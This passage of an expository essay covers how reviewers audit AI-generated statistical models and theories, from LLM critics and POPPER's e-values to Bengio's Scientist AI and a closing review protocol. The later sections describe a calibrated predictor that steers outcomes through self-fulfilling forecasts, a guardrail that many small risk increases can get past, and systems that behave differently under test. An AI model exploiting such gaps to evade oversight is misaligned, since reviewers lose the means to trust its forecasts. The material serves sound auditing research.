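Picking the best revision somewhat overstates the method's performance. Each original model could have up to 15 revisions, from five critiques with three attempts each. If all 15 were no better than the original and their scores varied independently, the best would beat it by at least two standard errors about 29% of the time. The 82% is well above that. The advantage over a simpler critic is less certain. A language model that saw only the program, with no description of the data and no tests, won 29% of direct comparisons, against 53% for the full system.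 Those percentages are consistent with 5 wins against 9, a split that chance alone could easily produce.

These results come from a 2024 model that newer ones have replaced, so they probably understate what a current model could propose. Even with a better model, the p-value formula would still count only replications at or above the observed value, so the check would miss an unusually low value unless another test quantity reversed the sign. The published datasets are also standard teaching examples that may have been in gpt-4-turbo's training data.

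### Why the false positive rate matched the threshold

In the second experiment, the false positive rate closely followed the chosen threshold. This is surprising because posterior predictive p-values are usually conservative, and Li and colleagues do not explain it.

Two facts help explain why the rate did not go far above the threshold. The language model chose its test quantities without seeing the data, so the number of tests is known and the correction accounts for all of them. Also, by Meng's theorem, if the model is correct and its parameters come from the prior, each uncorrected p-value falls below 0.05/24 with probability at most 2 × 0.05/24, so the chance of any false alarm among 24 tests is at most 10%.

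But the false positive rate should have been lower than the threshold. Many test quantities closely track the fitted parameters, so their p-values cluster around one half. The 24 proposed tests also overlap, which makes the Bonferroni correction too strict. If all 24 used the same calibrated quantity, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.05 would be about 0.2%.

Three things could have pushed the rate back up:

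- Some of the proposals barely depend on the parameters. One was the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. Like the skewness, it is ancillary in a normal model, so its p-value is calibrated.
- The p-value is a plain share of simulations, so it can be exactly 0. With 1,000 replications, a calibrated test quantity gives 0 about once in 1,001 datasets, and 0 passes any threshold. Over 24 independent tests, that produces false alarms in about 2.4% of datasets even at a threshold of 0.01.
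- The sample was small. If half of the 120 datasets had no planted fault, a true rate of 5% would usually produce between 0 and 6 false alarms, or 0% to 10%.

I therefore read the result as evidence that false alarms stayed under control for three simple model families, not that test quantities written by a language model have calibrated p-values. An auditor who wants calibration can run the same functions in a holdout check, since the system accepts any replicated datasets.

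### Fixed checks for programs that language models write

Language models now also write the statistical models. *RefineStat*, a 2025 paper on synthesising probabilistic programs, runs these programs through posterior predictive checks and ranks them by leave-one-out prediction. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors a fixed battery of checks catches, with no language model choosing the test quantities. The battery compares features such as the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros, and also includes sampler diagnostics, simulation-based calibration and a score on held-out data.

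Fourteen types of error were planted in 10 families of model, for 200 faulty programs in all. Every program ran without error messages, so ordinary software tests found none of the planted errors.

| What the checker uses | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Also sampler diagnostics and simulation-based calibration | 62% | 2% |
| Also held-out predictions, compared with the best of a few standard models | 78% | 2% |
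| Held-out predictions compared with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

Only the first three rows describe a real audit, because nobody who has the correct program needs to check the faulty one. The 0% in the first row reflects the usual conservatism of posterior predictive checks. A program fails a check if the p-value is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, so four independent, calibrated checks would raise a false alarm on about 8% of correct programs. The 2% is a lower bound, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because they left out families in which the sampler fails even on the correct program.

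The battery did badly when the faulty model still matched the features the battery measured. It caught only 26% of programs that used the wrong formula to link the predictors to the outcome, even when it had the correct program for comparison.

Xu and colleagues then had nine language models write programs from neutral descriptions of a task. Among the programs that ran, the share with a statistical error ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o-mini. They returned the faulty programs to their writers with different kinds of feedback and counted the successful repairs. For the seven more capable writers, with 98 faulty programs between them, the results were:

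| Feedback to the writer | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| "All software tests pass" | 36% |
| Only a warning that the model may be wrong | 46% |
| A general checklist for Bayesian analysis | 63% |
| A review by another language model | 71% |
| The results of the statistical checks | 84% |

Telling the writer that the software tests had passed was worse than giving it no information, probably because the writer then assumed nothing needed fixing. The difference between the last two rows is modest but statistically significant (p = 0.029).

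### Testing a hypothesis with a sequence of experiments

Many scientific hypotheses are stated in ordinary language rather than as programs, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2." Interleukin-2 is a protein that immune cells use as a signal. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system for testing such hypotheses.

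The name refers to Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. What the system tries to refute is the null hypothesis, here that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2. Refuting the null counts as support for the original claim. Failing to refute it leaves the claim unsupported, not disproved. Each round has four steps:

1. A language model sees the names of the available tables and columns, but no data, and proposes something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true.
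2. Another call to the language model rates how strongly the null hypothesis implies the proposal, and the system discards weak ones.
3. A language model writes and runs code to test the proposal, which gives a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value, multiplies it by the earlier ones, and stops if the product is large enough.

An e-value is a number computed from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against the null. If the null is true, the probability that the e-value reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10, so rejecting the null at that threshold keeps the false alarm rate to at most 10%. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) calls e-values "statistical cousins of p-values".

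E-values behave like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against a forecaster. If the null hypothesis is true, no bet has a positive expected profit, however the gambler chooses the next bet or decides when to stop. An agent can look at the result so far, decide whether to run another experiment, and keep the same guarantee. P-values don't allow this. An agent that runs up to five independent experiments and stops at the first p-value below 0.1 will reject a true null hypothesis 41% of the time.

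POPPER converts p-values to e-values with the formula e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1. The published example is consistent with κ = 1/2, which gives e = 1/(2√p). When p is uniform, the average e-value is ∫₀¹ 1/(2√p) dp = 1, as the definition requires.

| Round | Experiment on ZAP70 | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical interactions with proteins of the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
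| 2 | Correlation with the activity of pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Effect of shared genetic variants in immune cells | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Link between rare mutations and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The third experiment produced no p-value, and the published total of 30.78 is correct only if that experiment was counted as having a p-value of 1. Since 30.78 is above 10, the system rejected the null hypothesis. The flexibility requires stronger evidence from a single experiment, which needs a p-value of 0.0025 to reach 10 on its own, although two experiments at 0.025 each are also enough.

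E-values can be multiplied only if each one remains valid given everything revealed in earlier rounds, and two analyses of the same table can violate that condition. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) points out that an average of e-values is also an e-value, so averaging would be a safer way to combine such analyses.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on hypotheses from six fields, using three datasets. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the data columns, which destroys any real relationship. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a target of 10%, the system accepted 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Without the relevance rating, it accepted up to 34% of the false ones. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians given the same task took almost ten times as long and had similar error rates, though the group was too small to show a modest difference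 in those rates.

The choice of language model mattered a great deal. These are all models from 2024:

| Language model | False hypotheses accepted, mixed fields | False hypotheses accepted, interleukin-2 | True hypotheses accepted, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 78% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15% | 12% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 10% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 8% | 58% |
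| o1 | 9% | 3% | 34% |

The theorem's 10% bound holds only if every p-value is valid and the null hypothesis implies each proposal. Claude 3.5 Haiku evidently violated these conditions often. Misread p-values were the most common cause of the failures that Huang and colleagues classified (36%), and in 17% the proposal did not follow from the null hypothesis.

The shuffled data are also an easy test of that second condition. In the second experiment on ZAP70, any gene that is active mainly in T cells, the immune cells that make most interleukin-2, would tend to correlate with the pathway across tissues, whether or not it regulates anything. The experiment could therefore support a false hypothesis. Shuffling hides this problem by removing the correlation, so the 10% is likely to be optimistic for real hypotheses that are false but plausible.

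*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies e-values to the search for many behaviours of a language model at once. It aims to limit the share of reported findings that are false, while POPPER limits the risk of a false result for one hypothesis at a time.

### Scoring a theory by someone else's predictions

POPPER tests existing claims, whereas *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) is designed to score theories that an AI system develops itself. The benchmark has ten simulated environments, such as the growth of dugongs (large sea mammals), predator and prey populations, and people's choices between immediate and delayed rewards. Each environment is a known probabilistic model, so the benchmark can generate the outcome of any experiment.

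A "scientist" agent chooses up to ten experiments, sees the results and writes an explanation of limited length. A "novice" agent, which has seen no experiments, reads the explanation and predicts new outcomes. The score is the novice's error minus the error of always guessing the average, all divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes, so lower is better. If the novice's error is 5, the error of guessing the average is 8 and the standard deviation is 10, the score is (5 − 8)/10 = −0.3.

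The scientists were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four open models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Larger models usually wrote more useful explanations, but novices given these explanations still predicted worse than scientists that had seen the experiments. The explanations helped novices predict dugong growth but hardly helped them predict moral judgments. Telling the scientist what the environment represented often made no difference or made results worse, partly because the models kept assuming, for example, that a signal fades evenly around the origin. Letting the scientist write and fit a statistical program did not reliably help either, because the scientist tended to choose formulas that were too simple.

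The newer system in *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) represents the theory as a set of equations, so no novice has to interpret it. The system keeps a pool of candidate models, each weighted by its posterior probability, and chooses the next experiment so that their predictions disagree. It then checks the best model's predictions. If the error is too large, it asks a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, for new candidates, fits them and drops the weakest. This provides a replacement for the rejected model, which a failed check alone does not.

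Murphy evaluates the system on held-out experiments rather than on whether it recovers the true mechanism. His examples from simulated chemistry show why the two can differ. One discovered law contained three factors absent from the true law, yet it passed the accuracy threshold with an error of 0.033 against a limit of 0.05. For another reaction, the system chose a curve that levels off where the true rate keeps rising, and it failed with an error of 0.115. A rival system passed on that reaction with an error of 0.018 but failed on the first with 0.750.

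### Checking a language model on the task in its prompt

People often use in-context learning, which means giving a language model a few solved examples and asking it to continue. For instance, a prompt may list film reviews labelled positive or negative and end with an unlabelled one. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) adapts the predictive check to decide whether the model suits the task.

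One method treats the language model as if it held a posterior over possible explanations of the examples. Researchers can sample more examples from this posterior's predictions, but not the explanations themselves, so the method has the model generate a long sequence of further examples, each conditioned on all the earlier ones.

The coin shows why this works. After seven heads in ten tosses, the next toss is heads with probability 8/12. Simulate that toss, add it to the record, update the probability, and continue. The share of heads among the simulated tosses settles down to a different value on each run, and over many runs those values follow Beta(8,4), the posterior for θ. So a long simulated future stands in for one draw of θ. The procedure is:

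1. Start from the examples in the prompt and have the model generate more, one after another.
2. Conditioned on this longer list, generate a replicated dataset of independent examples.
3. Compute the model's loss on the replicated examples and on real examples held back from the prompt. The loss is the average of −log p over the words or word fragments in an example, where p is the probability that the model gave to each.
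4. Repeat, and report the share of runs in which the replicated loss is at least as large as the real one.

A low share means that the real examples are less probable under the model than its own examples are. The real examples are new to the model, so the check does not use the same data twice.

Jesson and colleagues tested this check on Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model. The model was good at labelling film reviews and news topics, but close to guessing when it had to say whether two medical questions meant the same thing or whether one sentence implied another. The p-value separated the two groups of tasks better than chance at every threshold tried, but it was coarse, because with 20 replications it can only be a multiple of 0.05.

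The method assumes that the model's predictions don't depend on the order of the examples, which is only approximately true of real language models. Some evidence from trained networks supports the Bayesian reading. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) studies transformers trained on synthetic data to produce these distributions, and *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds that a posterior-weighted average of a few strategies explains much of how networks predict from examples. Neither paper shows that a general-purpose language model does the same with medical questions.

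I worry more about the test quantity, because it comes from the model under test. A model that gives every yes-or-no label a 50% chance has the same loss on real and replicated labels, so the check cannot detect from the labels that the model is guessing. The loss is also averaged over the whole example. If an example has 40 tokens and the label is one of them, guessing the label adds only about 0.02 to the average. The check may therefore react mainly to unfamiliar text, and could reject a model that would have labelled that text correctly.

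### Critics with the same blind spots

The same problem can arise whenever the critic resembles the language model that wrote the program it checks. Suppose there are 100 kinds of modelling error and a language model can recognise 80 of them. If it avoids those 80 when it writes a program, the program will contain only errors of the other 20 kinds, and the model will find none of them when it reviews the program. On a benchmark with planted errors of all 100 kinds, the same model would score 80%. CriticAL's true positive rate was measured on planted errors, so it may overstate how well a critic would do on programs written by a similar model.

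The overlap is incomplete in practice. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the capable models repaired 46% of their own faulty programs after only a warning, so many of the mistakes were probably lapses. Some of those repairs may have been lucky, since a model warned of a problem can simply switch to a more flexible distribution. The measured results of fixed checks still helped more than a review by another language model.

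The effect of a shared blind spot depends on the language model's role. In CriticAL, code computes the p-values, so a poor critic does not raise more false alarms, but it misses errors, which makes a pass less trustworthy. POPPER is more vulnerable because one language model both designs the experiments and judges whether they are relevant. In a sample of 90 proposals, it rated 85% as strongly implied by the null hypothesis, while human raters accepted 77%. Each irrelevant experiment it accepts can support a false claim.

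BoxingGym checks predictions against a simulator, so a mistake that the scientist and novice share will lower the score. Correct assumptions that they share are the problem, because a GPT-4o novice can use them to fill gaps in a GPT-4o scientist's explanation. The explanation may then score well even though a person could not predict anything from it.

A critic from another developer may help, but models trained on similar text could still miss the same errors. It is safer to run a fixed battery of checks alongside the critic, and to test the critic on errors that similar models have made. An auditor can collect these without much difficulty by having language models write programs for data from a known process, as Xu and colleagues did, and using held-out predictions to find which programs are wrong. The auditor can then count how many of the wrong programs the critic catches.

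## Reviewing an AI's theories by predictions or by reasoning

Most of the systems in the last section expressed their theories as programs or equations, which anyone can run. An AI system may also state a theory in a sentence. People can read the sentence, but the score used to rank it against competing theories may come from a neural network whose workings nobody can interpret.

### A readable sentence with an opaque score

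Suppose an AI system proposes that "drug A lowers blood pressure by about 5 mmHg in adults over 60". To find the posterior probability of this hypothesis, the system needs a likelihood, but the sentence doesn't give a formula for one. It leaves out everything else that affects the data, such as the patients' diets and the accuracy of the instruments, and exact inference would have to average over all of these. Bengio and colleagues therefore expected that the system they designed in 2025 might use its own neural network, called a likelihood network in this role, to estimate how probable the data are under each theory.

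An error in the likelihood network changes the conclusion without changing the sentence that the reviewer reads. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 200 people and a placebo to another 200. Changes in blood pressure vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, so the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 1.5 mmHg. Blood pressure falls by an average of 4 mmHg more in the drug group. This result is 28 times as probable if the true difference is 5 mmHg as it is if the true difference is 0. If the two differences were equally likely before the trial, the probability that the drug works is now 97%. A likelihood network that used twice the correct standard error would compute a ratio of 2.3 instead of 28, which gives a probability of 70%.

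The network can also penalise a theory for being hard to compute with. Detailed theories often give high probability to only a few outcomes, and an approximation that misses those outcomes underestimates the likelihood. Bengio and colleagues consider this useful because it leads the system to use chemistry instead of quantum physics for large molecules. For a reviewer, though, a low probability may reflect the difficulty of the calculation rather than a poor fit to the data.

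### Gaps of meaning and gaps of fit

A reviewer who cannot interpret the network can still compare what a competent reader expects from the sentence stating its theory, what the network simulates when it treats that sentence as true, and what a trial shows. A mismatch between the reader's expectations and the simulation shows that the network uses the sentence differently from how the reader understands it, while a mismatch between the simulation and the trial shows that the network's predictions don't fit the data.

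Suppose blood pressure falls by 3 mmHg even on the placebo, partly because people tend to enrol when their readings are unusually high. A doctor takes the sentence to mean that blood pressure will fall 5 mmHg more in the drug group than in the placebo group. The network may instead treat 5 mmHg as the total fall in the drug group, so its simulated groups differ by only 2 mmHg.

| Reader expects | Network simulates | Trial shows | Explanation |
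|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | No gap |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | The reader and the network agree on the meaning, and the theory is wrong |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | The network predicts well, but the sentence misleads the reader |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | The sentence is right as the reader understands it, but the network will score it too low |

The error in the third row is the easiest to miss. The doctor expects more than twice the real benefit, even though the network's predictions pass every check against the trial.

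A gap of meaning is easy to find because it requires no patients. A thousand simulated trials of 400 people each are enough to estimate the network's average difference to within about 0.1 mmHg. Finding a gap of fit requires a trial with real people. If the theory predicts a difference of 5 mmHg and the true difference is 2 mmHg, the trial needs about 390 people in each group to reject the theory with 80% power at a significance threshold of 0.05.

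The reviewer should look at the whole spread of simulations as well as their average. Bengio and colleagues want their system to represent an ambiguous sentence as uncertainty between its readings instead of settling on one. If a network gave equal weight to the two readings above, the average difference across its simulations would be 3.5, which matches neither reading. If the reviewer asks for simulated trials with 20,000 people in each group, the noise almost disappears and the results form two clusters, one near 2 and one near 5.

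A panel of doctors is less likely than BoxingGym's novice to fill gaps in the sentence with the system's assumptions. But the panel has to write down its expectations before it sees the simulations, or it may adopt the network's interpretation of the sentence.

Bengio and colleagues suggest further tests of meaning that need neither patients nor a panel. A reviewer can apply them to the drug sentence:

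- Paraphrase or translate the sentence and check that its probability stays the same.
- Ask about something that follows from it, such as "drug A lowers blood pressure in adults over 60". This can't be less probable than the original sentence.
- Ask about something that contradicts it, such as "drug A has no effect on blood pressure in adults over 60". The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.
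- Compare "drug A lowers blood pressure" with "the manufacturer said that drug A lowers blood pressure", which can be true when the first is false.

A system can pass all of these and still be wrong. If the network consistently treats every claim about a drug's effect as a claim about the total fall, its probabilities and paraphrases will be coherent. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) named shifts of meaning as the part of his plan most likely to cause trouble. He said he had arguments against them but could not completely rule them out, and proposed comparing the system's use of language with that of an ordinary language model. This comparison would find peculiar readings but not errors that both systems had learned from similar text.

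### The parts of the Scientist AI

The Scientist AI would apply this arrangement to questions of every kind. In the 2025 design, a world model generates the theories and a neural network, called the inference machine, answers questions. Much of the network's training data would come from simulations of the theories, so its accuracy would depend more on computing power than on the amount of real data. The 2026 paper describes the system in more detail, in four parts.

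The system turns raw text into contextualized statements, which are either true or false, and labels each one as a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, proofs and program outputs. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source made a claim on a certain date. A press release about drug A enters the data as "the manufacturer claimed that drug A lowers blood pressure", which is true even if the drug has no effect.

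The predictor is a neural network that takes a question and some context and estimates the posterior probability of the answer. It keeps no memory between questions.

A second trained component, the explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might explain the evidence, and the predictor gives a probability to each. When the evidence is a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. Suppose the system initially gives drug A a 20% chance of working, and the manufacturer would issue a press release saying it works 90% of the time if the drug worked and 30% of the time if it didn't. The press release raises the probability that the drug works to 43%. If the predictor gives a large new trial a 90% chance of success if the drug works and 5% if it doesn't, the system's answer, averaged over both possibilities, is 41%.

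Before releasing an answer, the guardrail estimates the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by at least a set threshold. A rise in risk from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70, and a rise from one in a million to two in a million increases them by 0.69. The guardrail therefore treats doubling a tiny risk almost the same as doubling a substantial one.

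The explainer lets a reviewer see what an answer depends on. The 41%, for example, depends on whether the drug works, and the reviewer can object if the explanation leaves out something important, such as side effects. But the 90%, the 5% and the 30% come from the predictor, and nobody can follow how it computed them.

### Claims without an outcome

A reviewer can check some outputs of such a system against the world and others only indirectly or not at all.

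| Claim by the system | What the reviewer can compare it with |
|---|---|
| "The groups in the next trial will differ by more than 3 mmHg" | The trial |
| "The manufacturer claimed in May that the drug works" | The manufacturer's records |
| "The posterior probability that the drug works is between 0.90 and 0.95" | An exact calculation, in problems small enough to allow one |
| "The manufacturer meant to exaggerate" | Other predictions that follow from it |
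| "The risk of a fatal reaction is 1 in 10 million" | In any feasible trial, probably a count of zero |
| "Releasing this answer would cause harm" | Nothing, if the guardrail withholds the answer |

Bengio and colleagues classify intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable and say that the system can generally only infer their probability, so they ask about that probability instead. Nobody can observe whether the manufacturer meant to exaggerate, but the prior and the data determine the posterior probability that it did. A statement that this probability is below 0.3 is therefore mathematically true or false, and training can in principle make the system accurate about such statements.

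Changing the question helps less with auditing than with training, because reviewers can compute the posterior only for small cases, not realistic ones. For example, after seven heads in ten tosses, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.89, so the system should be nearly certain that the posterior probability is between 0.85 and 0.95. Many such problems would test whether the network approximates Bayesian inference in simple settings. They would not show that it does so when reasoning about the manufacturer's motives, or that the posterior itself is close to the truth.

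Claims about intentions can also have observable consequences. Suppose 60% of a manufacturer's unpublished results would be unfavourable if it meant to exaggerate, and 30% if it did not. If a reviewer finds ten unpublished results and seven are unfavourable, the odds that the manufacturer meant to exaggerate rise by a factor of 24. A system that gave this a 20% probability should raise it to about 86%. But a careless manufacturer that let journals choose what to publish would leave the same pattern, so this test can't separate intent from neglect. The theories about X and Y had the same problem, and in this case nobody can run the experiment that would settle it.

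When a guardrail withholds an answer, it prevents the outcome that would test its estimate. A good record on the answers it released is weak evidence about those it withheld, because it withheld them for being different. For minor harms, the reviewer could release a random 2% of the withheld answers and count how many cause harm. For serious harms, the reviewer would have to use a simulation and trust that it is accurate.

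In his talk, Bengio treats the predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown", depending on whether its probability is near 1, near 0 or in between. He argues that with enough data and computation its confident answers become reliable, although it may answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth. Reviewers can test whether the confident answers are reliable wherever outcomes exist. If a calibrated system gives each of 200 independent statements a probability of at least 95%, 16 or more of them will be false less than 5% of the time. If 10% of such statements are false, the reviewer will find at least 16 false ones about 86% of the time. Unnecessary "unknown" answers are harder to detect, because the reviewer must already know the truth.

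### What the designers concede

The safety argument in the 2026 paper depends on how the developers train the predictor. Training must not favour a predictor because of the effects its answers would have on the world. Formally, training must proceed in the same way if future outcomes that the prior treats as equivalent are exchanged. Bengio and colleagues call this a strong requirement that is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior".

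One of their examples shows the difficulty. A number moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast influences the direction. If the forecast gives a step to the right any probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true probability. One predictor always forecasts 50%, so the number wanders. Another forecasts 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10, which drives the number from 0 to 10 in about 20 steps on average and then keeps it nearby. Both predictors are perfectly calibrated, so comparing forecasts with outcomes can't reveal which one steers the number.

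The formal requirement would exclude the second predictor, which leans right at both −3 and +3. Symmetry requires a predictor that leans right at −3 to lean left equally strongly at +3. The requirement doesn't exclude a predictor that pulls the number towards 0, because that pull is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the system's language can express.

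They also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount despite the guardrail:

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the bound is one in a million. Nobody can compute either number directly, so the theorem's usefulness depends on how strong the arguments are that both are small.

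The argument about R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a chatbot could do severe harm to 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical replies to each. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Mistakes with a common cause are not independent. For example, if one predictor in 10,000 misunderstood the sentence that defines the harm and so approved all 10,000 replies, R would be at least 10⁻⁴. The safety case therefore relies on the system understanding language correctly, which the tests of meaning above can only partly check.

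Reviewers can look for dangerous predictors by sampling untrained networks or by deliberate search. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but Bengio and colleagues accept that finding none would not prove it. Suppose a reviewer tests 10,000 networks with the same loss and finds no dangerous ones. This rules out a dangerous share above about 3 in 10,000, but if C is a thousand, the bound on the probability of danger is still 30%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require testing about three billion networks.

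The paper also concedes that the guardrail evaluates each answer separately, so many small increases in risk may add up. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and each of 50 answers adds 0.09 to the log-odds of the same harm. The guardrail releases all of them, and the risk rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 11,000. The paper says that developers must check or assume that the total risk stays acceptable.

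*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) is an announcement from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build the system. It describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and notes that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. It also quotes a LawZero director who calls the Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring other AI systems. The system is unfinished, and this claim goes well beyond what the paper establishes.

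### Objections from outside

Critics object that a system that only reads data can't tell causes from correlations. The 2026 paper partly accepts this, and notes that some causal theories will remain indistinguishable, such as the theory that a mass in kilograms determines the mass in pounds and the theory that the reverse is true. Its system would still learn causes from records of past experiments. Where those records don't settle a question, a correct posterior stays split between the possible answers. When someone sets X to 2, one of the two earlier theories about X and Y predicts an average Y of 1.2, and the other predicts 0. A system that starts with even odds on them and has seen only observational data should give a 50% chance that Y would average above 0.6. A reviewer can check this without running the experiment, and an answer of 95% would show that the system had chosen a theory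 without evidence.

Another objection is that accurate answers can be dangerous. Someone might ask how to cure a disease and receive a workable plan that includes building an AI agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that asking the system for plans could bring back the risks of agents, and they rely on the guardrail to stop harmful plans. An audit of forecasts would not flag such a plan, since it might work exactly as predicted.

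### The case for checking predictions

The best reason to check predictions is still that a system's stated reasoning may not be the reasoning it used. This applies to the chain of thought that many language models write out before they answer. A fluent argument for a wrong conclusion can also persuade reviewers. If they accept 90% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones, acceptance raises the probability that an argument is sound from 50% to only 60%. If differences of 5 and 2 mmHg are equally likely beforehand, passing the blood pressure trial, with 390 people in each group, raises the probability that the difference is 5 mmHg to 83%.

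Bengio and colleagues designed the explainer to narrow this gap. The final answer depends on the probabilities of the explainer's statements, and training penalises an explanation whose probabilities do not support the conclusion. A reviewer can test this by treating the explanation as a set of predictions. In the example of the new trial, the system answers 41% and explains that success depends on whether drug A works. If the reviewer adds to the question that the drug works, the answer should rise to 90%, and if the reviewer adds that it does not, the answer should fall to 5%. If the answer stays near 41% in both cases, it does not depend on the stated premise.

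This test is limited because the system can answer either directly from the network or by averaging over an explanation. A reviewer should ask which method produced the answer under review and get the answers from both. If the direct answer is 75% and the averaged answer is 41%, the explanation does not account for the direct answer.

Checks on predictions also don't depend on progress in understanding neural networks. They work the same way for a Bayesian program, a language model and a human expert, so a reviewer can compare all three on the same trial.

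### The case for inspection

The case for inspecting a system's reasoning is strongest where its predictions give little information. The rarer a harm is, the more cases it takes to detect that a system underestimates it. The steering predictor above passes every check of its record because its forecasts are self-fulfilling. A system may also behave differently when it is tested.

Theories can also fail when conditions change, which is a more ordinary problem. Suppose an AI's theory predicts that drug A lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg. This is true for most people, but the drug does nothing for those with kidney disease, who make up 5% of patients. The average effect is 4.75 mmHg, which no realistic trial could distinguish from 5. A trial with 390 people in each group would include about 20 kidney patients in each, and a separate test on them would detect the failure only 18% of the time.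 The theory would probably pass, then fail badly in a kidney clinic. A reviewer who reads in the system's explanation that the drug acts through the kidneys will think of this group, and can ask for a trial with about 140 kidney patients in each group, which would detect the failure 80% of the time.

In a black-box audit, the auditor can only submit questions and see answers. Critics argue that access to the network's weights lets an auditor search systematically for inputs that cause failures, retrain the network to bring out hidden abilities, and examine its internal activity. Dwork and colleagues' results on levels of access support part of this. But an auditor who has the weights may still not understand them, since a probe may find a quantity that the network does not use, as with the orbit-predicting networks.

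For the Scientist AI, the most useful things to inspect are the training code, the data and the rule for choosing among versions of the network, rather than the weights. People can read all three, and the requirement that training ignore consequences applies to them. The 2026 paper describes a subtle violation, in which developers choose the version with the smallest errors after deployment. That rule would favour the steering predictor over one that forecast honestly but influenced the world less predictably.

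The same rule restricts what developers may do with an audit. If they keep whichever version does best in a review of published forecasts, the review rewards versions whose forecasts influence outcomes. Sealing the forecasts until the outcomes are known avoids this, because unseen forecasts can't affect them. The paper also allows developers to include observed outcomes as ordinary observations in the data for a later training run.

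Predictions give reviewers better evidence than inspection does about whether a theory fits the cases they can observe. Reviewers need inspection to learn how the developers selected the system and under what conditions its theories might fail, and it also often suggests the next predictive test.

### A protocol for review

A reviewer could combine these methods as follows, using drug A as the example:

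1. **Commit the theory.** Before the trial begins, the developer gives a third party the sentence, its main rivals, the probability of each, and a program that simulates trials from each. The theory must name its effect, such as 5 mmHg. This blocks the strategy in Sandroni's theorem.
2. **Check the meaning.** A panel of doctors writes down what it expects from the sentence, and the reviewer compares this with the simulations. If they disagree, the developer rewrites the sentence and commits it again.
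3. **Choose the test quantities.** The reviewer reads the theory and its explanation, then lists the quantities and groups of patients to test, including the kidney patients. The developer does not see the list until after the commitment.
4. **State the power.** The reviewer names the smallest error that matters and the number of patients needed to find it. Detecting a true difference of 2 instead of 5 takes 390 people in each group. If the reviewer tests three quantities and divides the threshold by three, it takes about 520.
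5. **Collect unseen data.** The forecasts stay sealed until the trial ends. The data must come from patients whose results did not exist when the developer committed the theory.
6. **Intervene.** The reviewer picks conditions under which the rival theories disagree, such as a different dose, and tests those too. If the system will publish forecasts in normal use, the reviewer also withholds a random half of them in a setting where mistakes are tolerable. If publishing a forecast of 75% raises the frequency of an event from 50% to 75%, about 60 published and 60 withheld forecasts will reveal the influence with 80% power.
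7. **Inspect what has no outcome.** The reviewer lists the claims that no data can test, such as those about intentions and prevented harms. For these, the reviewer checks the coherence of the probabilities and reads the training code, the labels on the data and the rule for choosing among versions.
8. **Report and repeat.** The report gives each result with its power and lists the untested claims separately. If the developer changes the system in response, the next review needs a new commitment and new patients.
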